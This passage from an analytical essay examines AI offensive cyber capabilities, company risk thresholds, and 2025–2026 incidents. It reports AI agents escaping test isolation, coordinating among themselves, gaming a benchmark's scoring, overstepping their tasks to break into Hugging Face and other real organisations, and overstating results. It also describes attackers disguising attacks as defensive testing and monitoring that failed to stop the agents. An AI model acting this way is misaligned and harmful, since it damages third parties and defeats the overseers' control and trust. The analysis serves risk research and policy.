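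A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals, broadly supports these findings. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus estimated that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These horizons come from self-contained tasks, so they don't show whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish.

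AISI tests AI models on simulated networks, which it calls "cyber ranges". *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Across seven models, each tenfold increase in the computing power that AISI let them use brought a roughly equal improvement in performance, with no sign of levelling off. A test that allows little computing power can therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

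In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small company network with weak defences. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

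A year earlier, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said that models' growing ability to work for long periods would make brute-force attacks possible, but that "any defended environment" would catch them fairly easily, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. The Zero Energy result makes that assurance hard to rely on. However, a range is only a simulation, and AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so members of the public would not get the same performance. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

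### From test scores to losses

A higher score on such a test doesn't show how much more damage attackers will do. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as an autonomous ransomware attack.

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to make that link for nine kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimated yearly losses in dollars from the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. All of these except the number of attempts are also in the formula for expected harm.

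The estimates started from a baseline of little or no AI use. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Because the factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can lead to much larger losses. If AI raised each factor by 50%, losses would be about five times as high, but a trial that measured only the chance of success would show an uplift of 1.5.

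With the best AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine cases, with the largest rise in phishing by amateurs. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, or the reverse. All four factors contributed to the increases, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

Nine human experts estimated the effects for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated ones, and the gap could exceed a factor of ten. The simulated experts' estimates also implied that AI reduced losses from elite espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of that reduction was an artefact,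 because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most costly possibilities.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the models they studied are now well out of date. The exercise is more useful as a list of what to measure, and it shows that a single uplift ratio leaves out most of the factors that determine losses.

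### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI chose the wording carefully, and each phrase sets a separate condition:

| Threshold | Wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | The model removes something that now limits how many attacks people can carry out. The attacks need not be new. |
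| High, first route | "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | It automates whole attacks on systems with fairly good protection. |
| High, second route | "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | It automates finding and using flaws that would matter in a real attack. |
| Critical, first route | "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | It produces working attacks on previously unknown flaws, including the most serious. |
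| | "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Success against one or two well-protected systems is not enough. |
| | "without human intervention" | Nobody guides the model along the way. |
| Critical, second route | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | It invents a new plan of attack and carries it out. |
| | "only a high level desired goal" | A person decides what to achieve, and the model works out how. |

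OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is close to Google DeepMind's approach, since both are about bottlenecks. Unlike OpenAI's High threshold for biology, it does not refer to novices or the tools of 2021, so an evaluator can decide that a model has reached it without comparing two groups of people. OpenAI uses 2021 instead in its general rule for which dangers to track, which requires that people could not already cause the same harm with tools from that year.

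At the Critical level, the person contributes very little. The first route requires only that the model can do the work unaided, while under the second someone still supplies a goal. The same ability would be dangerous whether a malicious user directed it or the model acted without authorisation, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both as ways a Critical model could cause severe harm.

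### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

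Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first model to reach Critical. The classification describes what the model can do, and OpenAI judged separately that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release.

The best evidence for the classification comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turn them into a working attack. When the experts realised that this version of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account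 within 12 hours.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test, is weaker evidence because some of the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

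The word "many" is the hardest part of the threshold to justify. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI had to judge how much protection makes a system "hardened" and how many systems count as "many". The higher rating was reasonable given the browser and operating system results, but another evaluator could have read the same words more strictly.

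None of these tests measured how much Astra helps a human attacker. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. This estimate is closer to what is needed for the attack-chain method, but it covers only the cost of running the model.

### What defenders gain

A measure that counts only the attacker's uplift can greatly overstate the harm, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers without AI can find ten flaws in a program and its makers fix two of them in time, leaving eight that attackers can use. With AI, attackers can find 40:

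| Flaws fixed in time | Flaws attackers can still use | Change from before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 4 | Half as many |
| 32 | 8 | No change |
| 16 | 24 | Three times as many |

In every row, attackers have become four times as good at finding flaws, so a test of attackers alone would measure the same uplift in each, but the harm depends on how many flaws defenders fix first.

Defenders can also raise an attacker's costs without fixing every flaw. In the earlier example, AI cut the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $37,000. If better protection then tripled the cost of getting in, the total would rise to $67,000. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues suggest using the attack chain to compare defences by how much they add to an attacker's costs.

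Murray and colleagues left defenders' reactions out of their estimates because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. That is plausible for the first months after a new model appears, since a criminal can start using it at once while a large company has to test and approve it. It is less plausible over several years. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, and they could still be right in the long run, even if attacks increase at first.

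Developers can help defenders by giving them access first, but the advantage may not last long. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Astra would appear between January and April 2027, and attackers could run it without the developer's safeguards.

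Finding a flaw early is only part of defending against attacks. After OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote reports and proposed repairs for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI notified the software's maintainers. The maintainers still have to check and publish each repair, and users have to install it. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, and Astra is very good at turning known flaws into working attacks. AI should therefore most benefit people who update their software quickly, and it may leave slow updaters in more danger than before.

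The balance also differs between kinds of attack. Better ways of finding software flaws do little to protect someone who receives a convincing phishing message, and Murray and colleagues found that losses from phishing increased the most.

Safeguards that reduce attackers' uplift can also reduce defenders' uplift. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to slow or stop some legitimate security work at first. If the blocked users would have fixed more flaws than attackers would have exploited, the restriction would increase harm even though the measured uplift to attackers would fall.

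## Attacks carried out by AI agents

The misuse argument assumes that a person intends the harm and directs the work, with AI as the instrument. Intending an attack and directing it are different things. AI agents have now carried out real intrusions in which people did very little of the directing, and others that nobody intended. These attacks differ in what people contribute:

- In a *directed* attack, a person decides on each step and uses AI to do it faster or better.
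- In a *delegated* attack, a person sets the goal, and agents plan and carry out most of the steps.
- In an *unintended* attack, nobody wanted the victim attacked. Agents break into a system while working on some other task.

Measurements of uplift apply best to directed attacks, because the person's own skill still matters throughout. Google reported what appears to be such a case in May 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Google Says Hackers Are Pushing Innovation in AI-Enabled Hacking Operations* (2026), a well-known criminal group used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and to write an attack on it. The group planned to use the attack on many targets at once but never did.

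Directing an AI agent and delegating to it differ by degree, since a person can approve every step, a few important ones or none. In the best-documented delegated attack, a person approved some steps but not all.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

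The group had built a framework that gave copies of Claude separate technical tasks and combined the results. They presented the work to Claude as defensive security testing, hiding the purpose of its attacks on real organisations. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In an earlier case, which the company had identified that June, people still directed the operation closely.

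People made the main decisions in the espionage campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from research to break-in, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and decided which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

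An operator who spends ten minutes on every four hours of the model's work could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. But the estimate of 80 to 90% measures the model's share of the labour, not its control over the attack. The operator could still have prevented a break-in by refusing to approve it.

Lawfare reported that security researchers were surprisingly sceptical of Anthropic's report. One objection was that the group had relied on freely available hacking tools, which defenders should be able to detect more easily than custom-made ones. Lawfare replied that the innovation was the framework, and that the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation.

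That answers the objection well, but it makes the campaign weaker evidence about unskilled attackers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group had put significant time and effort into building the framework. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out similar attacks, though in 2025 they would have needed someone else to build the framework for them.

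Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders can't check the estimate of Claude's share of the work, because it comes from Anthropic's own records of requests and activity. The campaign shows how much work people can delegate to AI, but the uplift they got is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the same group would have broken into without it.

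### Google's fully automated attack

A year later, the need to check results apparently deterred some attackers less than others from delegating work to AI. On November 16, 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack in which AI carried out every stage of the intrusion without human involvement. The system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", combines several agents and language models, some of them running on the attackers' own machines (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). When a software maker publishes a patch, exploit_agent works out which flaw it fixes, then writes an attack and launches it against systems that may not have installed the patch yet.

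Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google attributes the attack to Russian speakers because the code contains comments in Russian, but it has not named a group or a state. The comments are weak evidence of who was responsible, since anyone could have written them or reused code that contained them.

The comments also show that the system had a human user. One file had instructions for the user on where to enter the access keys for the language models. Google's claim is therefore about the intrusion itself, since someone still had to set the system up and choose to run it.

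The fully automated tools left conspicuous traces because the attackers had given up stealth for speed. Other automated attempts often fail altogether. After developers repaired two flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, on October 21, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them.

Attackers are also using more flaws that software makers don't know about. Google counted 22 such flaws in use in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. Automation is a plausible cause, but better detection would also raise the count.

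Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) described the espionage campaign as fully automated, but Anthropic had claimed only that AI "largely executed" the attack without human intervention. The attack was not fully automated, because its operators still gave approvals and made checks. In May 2026, Google claimed that criminals had used AI to find a new flaw, which is a single part of an attack.

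As of September 2026, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. But it had seen a suspected Chinese espionage group try to build one with Gemini, Google's model, and had disabled the accounts and other assets involved.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who gave an AI coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents, and in less than six hours had planned, built and run a campaign that collected thousands of passwords and other credentials. This case is better evidence that delegating attacks to AI agents is becoming easier, because the espionage group needed a lot of time and effort to build its framework. Google has also seen attackers use free, publicly available frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia.

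### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them and had not asked them to attack anyone outside the test.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explains that in each task an agent must turn a reported flaw into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

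OpenAI wanted to measure everything the models could do, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work. It relied instead on isolating the agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. Most of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never intended to release. About 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

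OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the isolation failed. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal service meant for installing software. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face passwords and keys that users had accidentally made public. Between July 11 and July 13, they used these passwords and keys, along with more previously unknown flaws, to get into Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

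The agents did this to pass the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags. They kept looking for a way to fool a check that OpenAI was not using, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

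OpenAI let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so only a few per cent took part. But of the 533 already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined.

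Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Wijk and colleagues found that such hesitation very rarely changed what agents did. In an example from OpenAI, an agent stopped because the next step would harm real systems, then continued after another agent posted its approval and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

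The two investigations differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI emphasises cheating by finding answers online, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the scoring worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scoring, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' work. AI agents made these classifications, and the researchers did not have time to check them carefully.

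Wijk and colleagues' evidence has other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. They investigated only seven questions, which they had agreed on with OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their main findings are still convincing, because they had records from about 1,300 agents and a copy of the messages, and OpenAI's report describes the same events.

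### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before anyone had identified the model responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. By then, they had also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI linked them to the break-in on July 20 and announced this on July 21. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page technical report and the researchers' 91-page analysis both appeared on August 26.

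Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents overloaded the internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, a day before the agents got back onto the internet.

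OpenAI found afterwards that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when run with the instructions and software that customers get. The risk per run is therefore much lower in OpenAI's ordinary products, but they run far more often than tests do.

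### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 cyber test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

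The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it carried on. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. It considered early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
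- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. It found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, and the models used a connection that was already open rather than breaking out. This assessment is fair for the research model, which stopped, but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which should have acted differently given the information it had. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

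These tests also narrow Google's claim about exploit_agent. Claude had broken into a real organisation without human direction by April 2026, and OpenAI's agents had done so on a much larger scale by July. Google's November case was at most the first in which somebody wanted an attack and left the whole intrusion to AI.

### What changes in the expected-harm formula

The expected-harm formula works for directed attacks because a person's time limits how often they can try. Delegation loosens that limit, so the formula needs the number of attempts per attacker, which Murray and colleagues included in their estimates. Unintended attacks need a separate term, since nobody decides to make them:

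expected harm = the sum, over kinds of attacker, of (number who try × attempts by each × chance of success × damage from a success) + (number of agent runs × chance that a run turns into an attack × chance of success × damage from a success)

| Kind of attack | Does anyone intend the harm? | Main limit on the number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Yes | Attackers' time and skill |
| Delegated | Yes | Attackers' money and access to capable models |
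| Unintended | No | How many agents are running, and how often they exceed their task |

Delegating attacks to AI agents can greatly increase harm even if the number of criminals stays the same. Suppose an operator who used to manage one intrusion at a time now supervises 24, as the times in the espionage campaign would allow, but each attempt is half as likely to succeed because agents are careless and easy to detect. The operator would still succeed 12 times as often. In a trial that compared only the chance of success per attempt, the attacker would appear to do worse with AI.

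The risk of unintended attacks depends on how often an agent's ordinary work turns into an attack. It doesn't depend on the number of willing attackers or on uplift, because there is no attacker whose ability could increase. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 turned into an attack. That rate is not a good estimate for everyday use, because the runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and four of the six that became attacks hit the same company. But even a far lower rate could matter when companies run agents in very large numbers.

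Bostrom's calculation for the "apocalyptic residual" takes the same form when agents replace people. It assumes that each agent acts independently, but OpenAI's agents did not. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of attacking. If they act independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacks, and when any do, it is usually only one or two. If they always act together, the chance of any attack is 0.1%, but all 1,000 join in. Communication between agents can therefore make incidents rarer and much larger. It can also make each agent more capable, as it did at Hugging Face, where agents shared passwords and built on one another's discoveries.

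The absence of intent can also limit the damage. OpenAI's agents were looking for information about a test, and an extortionist with the same access could have done far more harm. But the threat of prison, which deters some criminals, doesn't deter an agent, so any deterrent has to work on the company that runs it.

These changes apply mostly to cyber attacks. Someone still has to do the physical work of a biological attack, and Righetti's estimates depend on how many people would want to carry one out. An agent could plan such an attack or order materials for it, but the incidents of 2026 offer no evidence about whether it could complete one without a willing person.

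### Were people still responsible?

One can accept all these facts and still deny that AI has replaced the human attacker. On this view, people built, aimed or released every one of these systems. Spies chose the 30 organisations. Someone configured exploit_agent and supplied the keys. OpenAI trained a model to be unusually persistent, gave it tasks that may have been impossible, told it to hack software and removed its usual safeguards. It then let the tests continue after a warning.

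This view rightly holds people responsible. California has sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking, according to a headline that accompanies Otto's article, and suing the company makes sense only if people could have prevented the attack. The view also helps correct for paying too much attention to rogue agents. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI agent push has been paying off for cybercriminals* points out that many human hackers are benefiting from the same tools.

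However, the human-attacker assumption requires a person who intends the harm, not just one whose actions contributed to it. The spies intended harm, and presumably so did whoever ran exploit_agent, which removed rival attackers' access to the systems it broke into. OpenAI's staff intended to run a safety test. Their decisions made the attack possible, but none of them chose Hugging Face as a target or would have approved the break-in.

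The successful break-ins all came from hacking tests, so a stronger version of the objection is that the agents attacked real systems only because people had told them to hack, and that an agent doing somebody's accounts might never do anything similar. However, OpenAI's technical report describes related behaviour in training tasks that did not involve hacking. In May, an agent that could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, and when its tools did not allow this, it took control of the computer it was running on. Neither agent attacked an outside company, but both went beyond their task in the same way as the agents in the hacking tests.

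One of METR's and Redwood's investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and expects others to use similar groups of agents deliberately. If they do, the same technology will produce both delegated and unintended attacks, and a victim may not be able to tell which kind it faces, as Hugging Face could not when it announced the break-in.

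The people responsible for an AI agent may not know that it is carrying out an attack, and so may be unable to call it off as a criminal who planned one could. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the break-in ended, and Anthropic discovered its earliest incident about three months after it happened.

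## How AI risks came to be divided into misuse and loss of control

Most companies' safety policies treat misuse and loss of control as separate dangers, each with its own tests and safeguards. They distinguish the two by whether a person intended the harm. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to classify this way, because people's decisions made it possible but nobody intended it. Researchers criticised an earlier version of this division years before AI agents could carry out such a break-in.

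### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, most people writing about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Misuse was the unethical use of AI by people, most clearly those with malicious motives. An accident was an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misunderstands its surroundings and crashes.

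Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, for example, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

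To cover such causes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives, and how those affect the technology. Suppose AI helped one country track another's nuclear missiles and submarines. In a crisis, the second country might strike first for fear of losing its weapons, even though nobody had misused AI and every system had worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

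Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by imagining that one person had behaved differently. If a more cautious engineer or a less malicious user would have made the harm much less likely, "accident" or "misuse" describes it well enough. If someone else under the same pressure would probably have done the same thing, replacing that person would do little to prevent the harm. The labels can overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add to the categories of accident and misuse rather than replace them.

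The categories of accident and misuse have both narrowed since then. Company policies on catastrophic risk barely cover accidents such as car crashes, and "accident" has been replaced by loss of control over very capable systems. "Misuse" once covered almost any unethical use and now mostly means help with weapons and cyber attacks. The uplift argument probably contributed to this, because developers could measure how much AI helps attackers, whereas they could not run a trial to find out whether AI makes a nuclear crisis more likely.

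### Categories in reports and laws

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 independent experts, still divides AI risks into three categories. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes them as malicious use, in which someone intentionally uses AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which come from widespread use.

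Biological weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation count as malicious use. Loss of control counts as a malfunction, as does a chatbot making up facts. This grouping is consistent, since nobody intends either, but the two have little else in common. The systemic risks are job losses and threats to people's ability to make their own choices. Competitive pressure of the kind that affected Uber's engineers appears in the report mainly as an obstacle to managing the other risks.

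The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The code does not sort these risks by intent, and its entry on weapons covers accidents as well as attacks. But it describes the danger from weapons and cyber attacks largely as help to malicious actors. The EU calls all four "systemic risks", a term the international report reserves for effects on society such as unemployment.

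Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is binding. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things:

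- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The clause on weapons follows the uplift argument closely. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than the person receiving it, so the clause can cover both novices and trained scientists. The law also excludes information publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. Californian law therefore contains a version of the marginal-risk argument with a pre-AI baseline, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

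The clause on cyber attacks and other crimes depends on how much people supervise the model, regardless of their intent. It covers both a criminal who has agents attack a company unsupervised and a laboratory whose unsupervised agents attack one by mistake. But it would probably not cover a criminal who uses AI to write an attack and then directs every step, even if the damage were greater. The espionage campaign of 2025 would be a hard case because it is arguable whether ten minutes of review after four hours of the model's work is meaningful oversight.

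SB 53 treats weapons as something AI helps people with and cyber attacks as something AI does by itself. That is a reasonable guess about where each danger will be greatest, but it leaves out skilled people who use AI to make their own cyber attacks much worse.

Many of these ideas came from companies. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, 11 other companies followed, and these frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Definitions still differ between the policy and the laws. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses statutory definitions in separate documents. An incident that killed 60 people could be catastrophic under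 Californian law but not the kind of event the policy mainly covers.

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026, has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research. The weapons thresholds differ in almost every respect:

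| | Existing weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model does for them | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Functionally substitute" for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
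| Scope of the work | Not specified | Everything from design to release |
| Possible harm | Catastrophic damage | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |

In the expected-harm formula, the threshold for existing weapons mainly concerns how many people could succeed, and the threshold for novel weapons mainly concerns how much damage a success would do. Sandbrink distinguished language models from biological design tools on the same basis, but Anthropic applies the distinction to a single general-purpose model.

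Some attackers fall between the thresholds. For example, a trained biologist working alone might get from a model the one skill they lacked to produce a known virus. Read literally, neither threshold would cover this case, because the biologist has more than a basic background and the model has not replaced a world-leading specialist. The gap matters less while Anthropic treats its leading models as if they had already crossed the lower threshold.

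### The rewording of May 2026

The threshold for novel weapons resembled the one for existing weapons until May 2026, when version 3.3 of the policy introduced the present wording. Before then, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

Anthropic called this a "clarification" in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and said its earlier reasons for concluding that a model had not crossed the threshold would hold equally well under the new text. But on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the new version "revises" the threshold to follow the danger more closely.

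The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* calls the change to Anthropic's policy another weakening, because helping attackers no longer counts unless the model can replace a leading specialist. The post doubts that a shortage of such specialists is the only important barrier to an attack, and says a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also says that the change raises the threshold, and questions Anthropic's decision not to run new trials with people afterward.

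The critics are right that the main change makes the threshold harder to reach. Helping an expert team is much easier than doing the work of a specialist it couldn't recruit, and the team must now be able to complete the whole project with the model. But the first critic is wrong that the new threshold is harder to reach in every respect. It includes weapons comparable in severity to COVID-19, while the old one applied only to weapons with effects "far beyond" those of COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

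Anthropic can also fairly argue that its practice didn't change, since it was already comparing models with a world-leading expert when it applied the old threshold. The revision brought the text into line with that practice, but it also meant that outsiders could no longer use a literal reading of "significantly help" to challenge the company.

For example, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 gave limited uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty bears on whether the model crossed the threshold under the old wording, because speeding up an expert-backed team is a way of helping it, but not under the new wording, where speed alone is irrelevant.

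### What companies leave out

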